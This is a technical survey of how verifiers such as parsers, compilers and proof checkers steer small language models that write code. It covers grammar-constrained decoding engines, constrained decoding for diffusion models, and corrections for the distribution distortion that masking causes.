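# External verifiers as steering signals for small language models in code and other formal languages

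## What a verifier is and where its signal can enter

An external verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a text by fixed rules. Common kinds include parsers, type checkers, compilers, test suites and proof checkers. Programmers relied on them long before language models existed, and researchers now also use their verdicts to steer language models that are writing code or another formal language. A formal language has rules exact enough for a machine to decide whether a text obeys them. Examples include programming languages and languages for database queries, configuration files and machine-checkable proofs.

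Much of this work concerns small models. In *SYSERTSKITE*, a research poster from SRI International, Graham-Lengrand hopes that the model "can be a lot smaller" if a trustworthy tool guides every step of the writing. Outside checks also compete with methods such as activation steering, which control a model by altering its internal state. Whether a verifier makes a smaller model sufficient, and whether it is more trustworthy than those methods, depends on what its verdict establishes and when the verdict reaches the model.

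### Why small models, and why formal languages

No agreed size separates small models from large ones. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published ceilings of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters, which is a workable ceiling, although some authors put it at 7 or even 3 billion.

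Small models are attractive mainly because they need fewer resources to run. The Nvidia paper estimates that a model of 7 billion parameters has 10 to 30 times lower latency, energy use and computation than one of 70 to 175 billion. A small model can also run on the user's own hardware, so prompts stay on the device and the model works offline, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. This matters most to organisations whose regulators restrict sending data to a cloud service. However, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) lists logging, disk security and telemetry as remaining sources of leaks when a model runs locally.

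A user who chooses a small model gives up reliability, even on simple formats. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile game, compares how models handle a request for JSON, a common data format. A large cloud model almost always returns valid JSON, while a small one may wrap the data in formatting marks, translate the field names into another language, stop partway through, or return valid JSON with the wrong values. A parser catches the stray marks and the incomplete text, and a check against a list of expected field names catches the translation, but neither catches the wrong values.

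The case for pairing small models with formal languages is roughly that a machine can find many of the model's mistakes with very little computation, which it could not do for a letter or a summary. But *A Review of Small Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that the standard validators for infrastructure files check only syntax and structure, not whether the file matches the request.

### How a language model writes code

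A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces. Common words tend to have their own token. In an example from *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024), the Python keyword `def` is one token, while a rarer name such as `incr_list` takes several.

At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities:

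p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually change. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the others have 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token is added to the text, and the loop repeats until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end.

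Because models sample their output, the same prompt can yield different programs. The difference may be a renamed variable or, as *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes, an entirely different algorithm. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs but also more that are plainly wrong. Researchers therefore generate several programs per task and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. If c of n independent programs pass, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1, this is c/n, the share of programs that pass.

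The probabilities in this loop reflect patterns in the training text, including patterns common in correct code, but no step checks whether the new text obeys the language's rules. The loop also never goes back to change a token, so a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later one, and the model tends to build on it.

### What each kind of verifier establishes

A short Java function shows how the verifiers differ. It should return the absolute value of an integer, so both 3 and −3 give 3.

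```java
static int magnitude(int x) {
    int r;
    if (x < 0) {
        r = -x;
    } else {
        r = x;
    }
    return r;
}
```

Each row below names a verifier and a fault that it catches but that the verifier above it misses.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | Fault in the function | Why the verifier above misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text has the form that the grammar requires | `if (x < 0 {` lacks a bracket | (lowest level) |
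| Type checker | The program uses values consistently with their types | `r = "x";` puts text into a number variable | The grammar asks only for some expression after the equals sign |
| Compiler | The program obeys all the language's static rules, those that a machine can check without running it | The `else` branch is missing | Every value still has the right type |
| Tests | The program gives the right results on chosen inputs | `r = x;` stands in both branches | No static rule forbids it, but −3 now gives −3 |
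| Proof checker | A stated property holds on all inputs | The function exactly as printed above | Tests with −3, 0 and 7 all pass |

The compiler's row depends on Java's rule of definite assignment, which has little to do with types. Oracle's *Chapter 16. Definite Assignment*, part of the language specification, sets out the rule that a program does not compile if it reads a local variable that might not have a value yet. Without the `else` branch, `r` has no value when `x` is zero or positive, so a program that then reads `r` does not compile.

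The last row is less obvious. A Java `int` runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest number has no positive counterpart. Negating it gives the same negative number, so the claim "the result is never negative" is false and has no valid proof for a proof checker to accept. Few people would think to test that input. If the programmer excludes it, the claim becomes provable. A function that always returns 0 would also satisfy the claim, so a proof's usefulness depends on the property someone chose to state.

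Real software has bugs of this kind. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) used the proof language Lean to verify a published algorithm that keeps a model's output grammatical. They found an error in the algorithm's design that could let the model stop in the middle of a symbol. They also found an unstated assumption about whitespace that languages such as Python may not meet.

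The order in the table assumes a language like Java, where a program must compile before it can be tested. Python has no compulsory type check, so a test suite can pass even when a line that no test runs contains a type error. How much each level adds also depends on which mistakes models make. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) examined programs that openly available models wrote in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were failed type checks, which a parser alone would not have caught.

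### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it accepts only valid programs, and complete if it accepts every valid program. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Soundness and completeness are defined only relative to a choice of L. A parser can be sound and complete for "grammatical Java" and still be badly unsound for "Java that compiles". If L is the set of programs that do what the user asked, a suite of correct tests is complete, because every correct program passes, but unsound, because a wrong program may pass too. A proof checker is sound for the stated property but incomplete, because it rejects correct programs that come without a proof.

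For unfinished programs, soundness and completeness are defined in terms of viable prefixes. A prefix is the beginning of a text, and it is viable if some continuation, possibly an empty one, turns it into a member of L. A prefix checker decides whether a prefix is viable. It is sound if it accepts only viable prefixes and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound prefix checker can let the model continue from a prefix that can no longer become a valid program, while an incomplete one rejects some prefixes that still can.

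Bhat and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" as above, but Ugare and colleagues swap them, calling their algorithm sound because it keeps every valid token and complete where it rejects every invalid one.

### Why an ordinary compiler cannot judge a prefix

The existing compiler is poorly suited to checking code after every token because it checks whether the text is already a valid program. Given the first three lines of `magnitude`, it reports missing brackets, although the function is correct so far.

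Even if we ignore errors about the missing end, a compiler can still reject a viable prefix, because other errors depend on code the model has not yet written. For example, a Java prefix might end at `return y` before anything named `y` has been declared. The compiler cannot find the name, but the prefix is viable because the class can declare `y` further down. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases in Rust, such as a call to a function defined later in the file or an expression whose type depends on a later use.

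Closing the open brackets and checking the result can also reject code that the model could still complete correctly. Mündler and colleagues give the example of the unfinished TypeScript call `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects text. The call fails the type check if it is closed there, but the model can make it valid by writing `.toString()` after `num`, which converts the number to text. A prefix checker has to search for such continuations, which a normal type checker doesn't need to do.

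Exact prefix checking is possible for grammars, and the corrected algorithm of Bhat and colleagues achieves it under their assumptions. For richer rules it is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every prefix. Builders of prefix checkers must then restrict the language or give up some soundness or completeness. Prefix checkers also take a lot of engineering work. The compiler part of Rust's codebase exceeds 600,000 lines, and a matching prefix checker would have to reproduce much of that logic.

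### Four points of entry

A verifier's signal can enter as early as the choice of a single token. In constrained decoding, a prefix checker tests the candidate tokens, and the decoder sets the probability of each failing token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the checker is sound, any completed text is valid. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that, for grammars, this guarantees the program's form but not that the model will finish or that the program will have the intended meaning. The method needs the model's probabilities at every step and control over sampling, so a user cannot add it to a model that a company offers only as a text service.

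A verifier can also check a program while it is being written. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) pause generation at the end of a statement, block or function, convert the text into a form that a compiler can process, and run the check. If it fails, their system deletes the text back to an earlier checkpoint and tries again with the error message in the model's context. This requires stopping and rewinding the decoder, so they used models with downloadable weights. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues need less access to the model. They fill the gaps in the partial program with placeholders, run the ordinary Rust compiler, and restart the model with the partial program and the error message as plain text. This works with any service that streams its output.

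Constrained decoding cannot take back a token, so it depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it misses no errors. When the model can revise, a later check will usually catch a missed error. A false alarm is worse, because it makes the model discard good code. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore insist on completeness, meaning no false alarms, and accept some unsoundness.

The simplest arrangement is to check the program once it is finished. The user can discard programs that fail, or return the error message and ask for a repair, which researchers call compiler-in-the-loop generation. This requires only sending and receiving text, and it uses the compiler unchanged. But the feedback comes late, so everything after the first fatal error may be wasted, and error messages can accumulate. Graham-Lengrand's poster gives an extreme example in which a program is a sequence of 1,000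 instructions with two options at each step, and the wrong option crashes it. Guessing the whole sequence before checking succeeds with probability 2^−1000, while checking after every instruction takes at most two tries per step. Ordinary code falls somewhere between these extremes, because many errors can be detected only long after the line that caused them.

Finally, verdicts can shape the model during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a verifier scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring programs more likely. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training on automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant recipe after a model's initial training. Reinforcement learning requires access to the weights. The trained model can run without a verifier, but then nothing checks the individual program.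 The choice of training tasks also matters because, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts it, the verifier scores "the specification it is given, not the task that was intended".

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal state during generation. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called the activations or hidden state. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to that state. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as h′ = h + αv, where h is the original state, v the vector and α the strength. A common way to build v is to run the model on examples with and without a certain behaviour, such as answers full of emoji and answers free of them, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's.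 The method leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to apply, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, but it requires access to the model's internal state. It makes a behaviour more or less likely but gives no verdict on the output, so it cannot reject a faulty program.

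## Grammar-constrained decoding: removing tokens that break the syntax

Grammar-constrained decoding is constrained decoding applied to syntax. The rules usually take the form of a context-free grammar, a list of rules that each state what one symbol may turn into, whatever stands around it. Such a grammar can express most of the syntax of Java, SQL or JSON, but a much smaller one is enough to show the method:

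S → ( S ) | x

An S is either another S in brackets or the letter x. The grammar therefore produces x, (x), ((x)) and so on, always with matching brackets.

### The masking algorithm

The decoder runs a parser alongside the model and repeats these steps:

1. Read the parser's state, which records what the text so far has left open.
2. Find the allowed tokens, those that leave the text a viable prefix. The end token counts as allowed only if the text is already complete.
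3. Set the score of every other token to minus infinity, so that its probability becomes zero.
4. Apply the softmax, which rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.
5. Pick a token, greedily or by sampling.
6. Add the token to the text, move the parser forward over its characters, and start again unless it was the end token.

The result of step 2 is a list with a 1 for each allowed token and a 0 for each forbidden one, which researchers call the token mask. If m(i) is the entry for token i and p(i) the model's own probability, the decoder samples from

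p′(i) = m(i)p(i) / Σ m(j)p(j), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The denominator is the feasible mass, the total probability that the model gave to allowed tokens.

Suppose the model has written "(x" and gives a probability of 0.5 to the token "))", 0.3 to ")" and 0.2 to the end token. One bracket is open, so the grammar allows only ")". The feasible mass is 0.3, and rescaling raises the probability of ")" to 1. If the model had written "((x" and given the same three probabilities, the grammar would allow both ")" and "))". The feasible mass would be 0.8, and the rescaled probabilities would be 0.375 for ")" and 0.625 for "))". Rescaling preserves the ratio between allowed tokens at each step, but over a whole program it can still push the model towards texts it would rarely have written without the constraint.

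Most of the difficulty is in step 2, building the mask. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, calls this "the entire problem" because the obvious method parses the whole text again for every candidate token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, writing one token would require 128,000 parses.

The decoder can avoid this by picking a token first and checking only that one. If the parser rejects it, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again. A rejection does not change the proportions among the other tokens, so the final choice follows the same probabilities as under masking. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026), a framework for combining constraints with search methods, supports both approaches, called eager (test every candidate) and lazy (test the chosen one). Lazy checking needs no preparation and is fast when the model mostly proposes valid tokens.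 It becomes slow when the feasible mass is low, since the decoder may have to reject many tokens before finding a valid one. It also has to wait for the model's scores, whereas a mask depends only on the text so far, so the processor can build it while the graphics card computes those scores.

### Why model tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, build their vocabularies from pieces that often occur together in text, without regard to any grammar. A token can therefore contain several grammar symbols (the token "))" contains two), part of one, or the end of one and the start of the next.

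A decoder that compared whole tokens with grammar symbols would never allow the token "))", even though ((x)) contains it. The model could still write two single brackets, but that would split the text in a way it may rarely have seen in training. Engines, the programs that compute masks, therefore work on smaller units. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), for example, defines the mask over the bytes that make up each token. The parser reads "))" one bracket at a time, so it accepts the token after "((x" but rejects it after "(x", where the first bracket closes the only open one.

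JSON has a harder version of the same case. In *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) discuss the token "}}" inside a nested object. The first brace closes the inner object, and the second may close the outer one only if that object already has all its required fields. Whether the token is valid depends on text the model may have written long before.

In programming languages, a lexer groups characters into terminals before parsing. Terminals are the smallest units of the grammar, such as names, numbers, keywords and operators. When the text so far ends in `int`, this could be the Java type or the start of a name such as `interval`, so an engine has to allow for both readings until the next character rules one out.

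### Finite automata and parser stacks

Some formats are simple enough to check with a finite automaton instead of a full parser. A date such as 2026-12-05, for example, is always four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. The automaton has a fixed set of states, and each character moves it from one state to another. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes the usual preparation. For each state, the engine runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton and lists those that end in a state from which the text can still be completed. During generation, the decoder only has to look up the list for the current state. After "2026", the list would contain the hyphen and, if the vocabulary has them, tokens such as "-1".

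Finite automata cannot match brackets nested to any depth, because tracking the open brackets would take an unlimited number of states. Setting a maximum depth makes the number finite, but it can still be large. Cao and colleagues show that the smallest automaton for g kinds of bracket nested at most d deep has 1 + (1 + g + g² + … + g^d) states. With three kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of ten, that is 88,574 states.

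Parsers for context-free grammars solve this with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. For the bracket grammar, the parser adds an entry at every "(" and removes one at every ")". The stack holds one entry after "(x" and two after "((x", so the parser accepts "))" only after the second. But there are infinitely many possible stacks, so the engine can no longer prepare one list of tokens per state.

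An engine can still do much of the checking in advance. If the parser rejects ")", it will also reject every longer token that starts with ")", so the engine can arrange the vocabulary as a tree and skip whole branches. It can also group tokens that the grammar treats alike. In C++, for example, the variable names `strings` and `filtered` are grammatically interchangeable, so one check covers both. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) used this to reduce the 128,256 tokens of a Llama model to about 3,100 classes for C++, after 1.3 seconds of preparation. The method does not change the output, because the grammar always accepts or rejects all tokens in a class together.

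Another approach sorts tokens by how much of the parser's stack the engine must check. After an opening bracket and an x, for example, the parser can always accept ")" and always reject "(", whatever the rest of the stack holds. Whether it can accept "))" depends on what is further down the stack. The engine can store the results that don't depend on the rest of the stack in advance and run the parser only on the remaining tokens.

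### From PICARD to XGrammar

The first engines did little computation in advance. PICARD (2021) tested only the model's most probable tokens. It converted these back into text and validated them at several levels of strictness, according to *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024). Synchromesh (2022) checked the whole vocabulary at every step, which the same paper considers impractical with current models. Its lasting contribution was the "completion engine", a component that takes a partial text and returns what may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) adopted this idea, using an incremental parser.

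Outlines introduced the prepared index in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), which reports that an index for a slightly extended Python grammar took only about 50 MB. The approach worked best for finite automata. For grammars that need a stack, *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* found that Outlines forbade some valid ways of splitting the text into tokens, the same problem as with "))".

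SynCode (Ugare et al., 2024) prepared masks for programming languages by checking at most the first two terminals in each token. This saved parsing during generation but let some invalid tokens through. *XGrammar* (2024) introduced the split into accepted, rejected and context-dependent tokens. It stored the results for every state of the grammar before generation, which works well if the grammar stays the same.

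With software agents, the grammar may change from one request to the next because each request may come with a different set of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds most masks only when generation first reaches the state that needs them, and reuses the parts that grammars share. This cut preparation time for tool calls from more than a second to about 10 milliseconds. In the paper's tests, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters ran at most 6% slower with the constraint than without it.

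Programming languages proved harder to constrain than tool calls. Sullivan and Koller ran XGrammar-2 on Bython, a variant of Python that marks blocks with braces instead of indentation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.4 seconds per program without constraints and 12.6 seconds with them. Sullivan and Koller's token classes cut the constrained time to 1.8 seconds. When the model wrote 16 programs at once, XGrammar-2 without the token classes had not finished the benchmark after 24 hours.

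### Classifying the parser stack

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) removes the context-dependent tokens altogether. The method works out in advance which parser stacks allow each token, rather than finding which tokens the current stack allows. This is a different team from the one behind XGrammar-2, despite the shared surnames.

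There are infinitely many possible stacks, but the team proved that for any token, a finite automaton can recognise the stacks that accept it by reading each stack as a text. The engine can then merge the automata for all tokens into one and attach a complete mask to each final state. During generation, it runs the merged automaton over the stack once and looks up the mask.

The bracket grammar shows why this can work. After the model writes the x, there are three cases. If no bracket is open, the grammar allows only the end token. If one is open, it allows ")", and if two or more are open, it allows both ")" and "))". The automaton needs to read at most two entries, so it stays small however deeply the brackets are nested.

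With the vocabulary of Llama 3, the method computed a mask in 2.3 to 2.6 microseconds for every grammar tested. LLGuidance, the fastest of the older engines, took about 1,350 microseconds for Java, 830 for SQL and 73 for JSON. The method's time per mask was the same with Gemma 3's vocabulary, which has twice as many tokens.

The time needed to build the mask matters most for small models, because they generate each token so quickly. In the *XGrammar-2* tests, an 8-billion-parameter model generated 96 tokens per second, or about one every 10 milliseconds, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model generated one every 1.7 milliseconds. A mask that takes 1.35 milliseconds to build would add about 13% to the larger model's time per token and about 80% to the smaller model's, unless the engine can build it while the model is computing.

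The cost moves to the preparation, which someone has to repeat for each combination of grammar and vocabulary. These are the figures for Llama 3:

| Grammar | Preparation time | Memory during preparation | Memory during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One JSON schema (average) | 28 seconds | 3 GiB | 2 MiB |
| Java | 8 minutes | 41 GiB | 390 MiB |
| Go | 20 minutes | 88 GiB | 2.4 GiB |
| SQL | 78 minutes | 255 GiB | 6.2 GiB |

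Li and colleagues suggest that model developers prepare the common languages once and share the files, which take up less than 60 MiB on disk. Users could then skip the preparation, but they would still need the memory during generation. SQL needs 6.2 GiB, about three times the size of a 1-billion-parameter model's weights at two bytes each, which is a serious drawback on a phone or laptop. The method also handles only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two readings at once, though most programming languages have such a grammar.

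Speed figures from different papers are hard to compare. In Li and colleagues' test, XGrammar needed 0.3 seconds per token for Java, which would add 30 seconds to a 100-token program. Sullivan and Koller found that XGrammar-2 added only 0.7 seconds to a whole C++ program, but they used a grammar that covers only part of C++ and gave the engine 16 processor threads. Li and colleagues used one thread and source files from real projects.

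### Diffusion language models

Everything so far assumes that the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of empty positions, predicts probabilities for all of them at once, fills in a few, and repeats until none are left. It may write the end of a line before the beginning. An ordinary parser cannot check text with gaps in the middle.

Filling several gaps in one step can also produce invalid text even when each token is valid on its own. Suppose the text is "_ x _", with one token missing on each side. The token "(" is possible on the left, since ")" could follow on the right. The token "))" is possible on the right, since "((" could stand on the left. If the model picks both in the same step, the result is "(x))", which has an unmatched parenthesis.

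*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) introduced the first method for context-free grammars. After the model proposes a token, the decoder checks whether the remaining gaps can still be filled to give a valid text. All possible completions of a partial text form a language that a finite automaton can describe. The overlap between this language and the grammar's language is also context-free, and an algorithm can decide whether it is empty. If it is, the decoder rejects the token and the model proposes another. For `int _ () { _ 2; }`, the overlap is not empty because it contains `int main() {return 2;}`.

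On C++ tasks, this check raised the share of syntactically valid programs by an average of 16 percentage points across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the share remained below 60% for all four, because decoding often reached the limit of 100 rejections before producing an acceptable token.

*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2025 check also wrongly assumes that any amount of text fits into a gap, while a diffusion model has a fixed number of positions. Suppose the model has written `for (` and proposes a closing bracket two positions later. Only one position remains between the brackets, but a `for` statement of this kind needs at least two semicolons there. The check accepts the bracket, and the program can no longer become valid.

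Zhang and colleagues instead fill the open gaps with the model's own guesses. For each proposed token, they draw ten fillings, run an ordinary parser on the results, and accept the token if at least one passes. A filling that passes proves that the text can still become valid, so the check is sound apart from the overall length limit. It is incomplete, because all ten fillings can fail even when another would have passed. In a trial on partial programs known to be completable, this happened in 2 to 3% of cases. After five rejections in a row, the decoder fills the gaps with the last guesses that passed and continues from there.

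Dream-7B wrote valid C++ on the first try in 76% of cases without constraints, 88% with the 2025 method and 96% with lookahead. Zhang and colleagues also tried forcing the models to write from left to right, so that an ordinary engine would work. This lowered LLaDA-8B's share of valid C++ from 74% to 66%, in some cases because the model repeated the same statement until it ran out of space.

Neither method finds the best combination of tokens, since both check proposals that the model made independently for each position. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) samples all positions jointly from the valid combinations, but only for formats that a finite automaton can describe. This is restrictive even for JSON, where the fields of an object may come in any order. An automaton has to track which fields the text already contains,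 so k required fields need at least 2^k states, or more than a million for 20 fields. Earlier systems avoided this by fixing the order of the fields.

Cao and colleagues keep the stack and the list of fields already written outside the automaton and consult them only during generation. On a standard benchmark of tool calls, their system could process every format, while an optimised automaton-based system could process 71 to 86%. Allowing fields in any order also raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37% to 82%, so the fixed order had been ruling out many correct answers.

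### What the guarantee covers

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees syntactically valid output if the engine computes the mask exactly and the model reaches the end token. This guarantee holds for any model, however small, because the mask alone enforces the syntax, but it does not cover types, names or meaning.

*Decode-Time Grammars* gives an example from TileLang, a language for programming graphics cards. When the grammar allowed any name as an operand, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote `T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)`. The line is grammatical, but nothing in the program is called `ictensor_q_newQ`, and every program the model wrote in this test failed for the same kind of reason. Grammar constraints can therefore remove only syntax errors, which were a small minority of the compilation errors that Mündler, He and colleagues found in TypeScript.

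Masking ensures that the text can still become valid, but the output is guaranteed to be valid only if the model reaches the end token. Under the bracket grammar, a model could write "(" forever without breaking a rule. In practice, users set a maximum length, and a program that hits the limit is usually only the beginning of a valid one.

Sullivan and Koller found that, with a limit of 500 tokens, the constrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced valid Bython in only 52% of cases, up from 7% without constraints. They attribute such failures to truncation. The model produced valid C++ in 75% of cases under the constraint, but they tested this by compiling, so some of the failures were probably type errors or undeclared names. The constraint can also make valid output less frequent. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote valid JSON every time without the constraint and 97% of the time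 with it, presumably because the mask blocked the end token and the model kept generating until it reached the limit.

Raising the limit helps if the model is close to finishing. Software can also complete the text, since the parser tracks which constructs are still open. Mündler and colleagues did this for their diffusion models by inserting a random valid completion whenever the model got stuck. For DreamCoder-7B, the share of syntactically valid C++ programs rose from 19% to 99%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 4.9% to 5.2%.

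## How masking distorts the model's choices, and how to correct it

A mask records whether a token can still lead to a valid text, but not how likely the model is to complete the text validly after choosing that token. Even an exact mask can therefore change which valid programs the model writes. A checker that rejects valid code causes a separate problem.

### The effect on a whole text

Let α(t) be the feasible mass at step t, the model's total probability for allowed tokens. Without a constraint, the model writes a text z with probability p(z), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of those probabilities by α(t), so it produces a valid text of n tokens with probability

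q(z) = p(z) / (α(1) × α(2) × … × α(n)).

A decoder that removed the invalid texts and changed nothing else would produce each valid text z with probability p(z)/Z, where Z is the total probability of all valid texts. Z is the same for every text, so the valid texts would keep their relative probabilities. Masking instead divides p(z) by the product of the α(t), which varies from text to text. It therefore favours texts that pass through points where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

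The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(z)/p(z)) over texts drawn from q. By the formula above, q(z)/p(z) is 1 divided by the product of the α(t), so

D(q‖p) = E[log(1/α(1)) + … + log(1/α(n))],

where E is the average over the texts that the masked model writes. With natural logarithms, a step with a feasible mass of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a step with 0.01 adds 4.6.

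Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call this sum a "projection tax" in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* and treat all of it as distortion. But any decoder that writes only valid texts must diverge from the model by at least log(1/Z), because it leaves out the invalid ones. Only the excess over this minimum reflects a change in the proportions among valid texts.

The effect appears even in a text of two tokens. The model starts with `a` (probability 0.9) or `b` (0.1), and the grammar allows both. The grammar then allows only one second token, which has a probability of 0.1 after `a` and 0.9 after `b`.

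| First token | p(z) | α(1) | α(2) | Share among valid texts, p(z)/Z | Probability under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The model gives the valid outputs equal probability, but masking selects *a* 90% of the time, and greedy decoding would select it every time. The mask has no effect on the first token, which can't be changed once the second is being chosen. The total divergence is 0.9 × log(10) + 0.1 × log(1/0.9), or 2.08. Of this, log(1/0.18) = 1.71 is unavoidable and the remaining 0.37 is distortion.

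The distortion can grow with length. *The Parser Already Knows*, by Özgü, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits at random, under a grammar in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so each should appear one time in 17, but with masking the model writes 00000 half the time.

### Rejection sampling and grammar-aligned decoding

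Rejection sampling is the obvious way to get the right proportions. The model writes without a mask, and the user discards the invalid texts. This is exact, but each valid text takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is 5.6 in the two-token example and far more in realistic cases. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write test scripts for the SQLite database in a prescribed format. Only 2 of 500 were valid, so each valid script took about 250 attempts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by recording prefixes that cannot become valid and never sampling them again. The method stays exact because it excludes only texts that are certain to be invalid.

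Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, still picks one token at a time but multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would reach a valid text if it continued freely from there. In the example, c is 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b, so the two tokens get equal weights of 0.09. With the true values of c, this gives exactly the right distribution. But computing c requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for a real grammar.

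Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, therefore estimates c as it generates texts. It starts with c = 1 for every token that the mask allows, so it generates the first text just as plain masking would. After each text, it subtracts from c the probability of the invalid continuations it has found. Suppose the first text starts with a, and 0.9 of the probability after a is on forbidden tokens. The algorithm then lowers c for a from 1 to 0.1, and the next text starts with a with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or 47%. Once the algorithm has also generated a text that starts with b, a and b are equally likely.

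A real grammar has far more dead ends. ASAp is exact only in the limit, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before it can avoid it, which makes it slow when there are many errors. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On their SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the right distribution than samples from plain masking.

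Özgü and colleagues estimate c in advance instead. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record whether each one is valid. They then train a small classifier to predict validity from the candidate token and the states of the parser and lexer, which the masking engine already tracks. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, their simplest classifier with all these inputs brought the output closer to the right distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars for logical expressions. Generating a text took 2.5 seconds with this classifier, 3.0 with masking and 16.6 with ASAp, which they stopped after 100 samples. The correction depends on the classifier's accuracy, and on one of four SQL queries it made the distortion worse. They measured divergence and speed but not whether the texts were correct more often.

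### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts at once and gives each a weight. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, put its cost close to that of beam search, an older method that also tracks several candidates. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it for code and other formal languages. Their version repeats three steps:

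1. Extend each unfinished text under the mask, by one token or by one line.
2. Multiply the text's weight by the feasible mass at each new token. If there is also a slower check, such as running the unfinished program, multiply by the change in its score. A text that fails gets a weight of zero.
3. When a few texts hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the current one in proportion to the weights. This copies the promising texts and drops the weak ones.

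Multiplying by the feasible mass cancels the division by α in the formula for q(z). With ten texts in the two-token example, about nine start with a and one with b. After the second token, each text starting with a has a weight of 0.1 and the one starting with b has a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 0.9.

The result is approximate for any fixed number of texts and approaches the exact distribution as that number grows. Loula and colleagues used ten texts, which means generating roughly ten times as many tokens as for one program, though a graphics card can process the texts in parallel. The slower checks added between 0.3 and 31 milliseconds per token on average.

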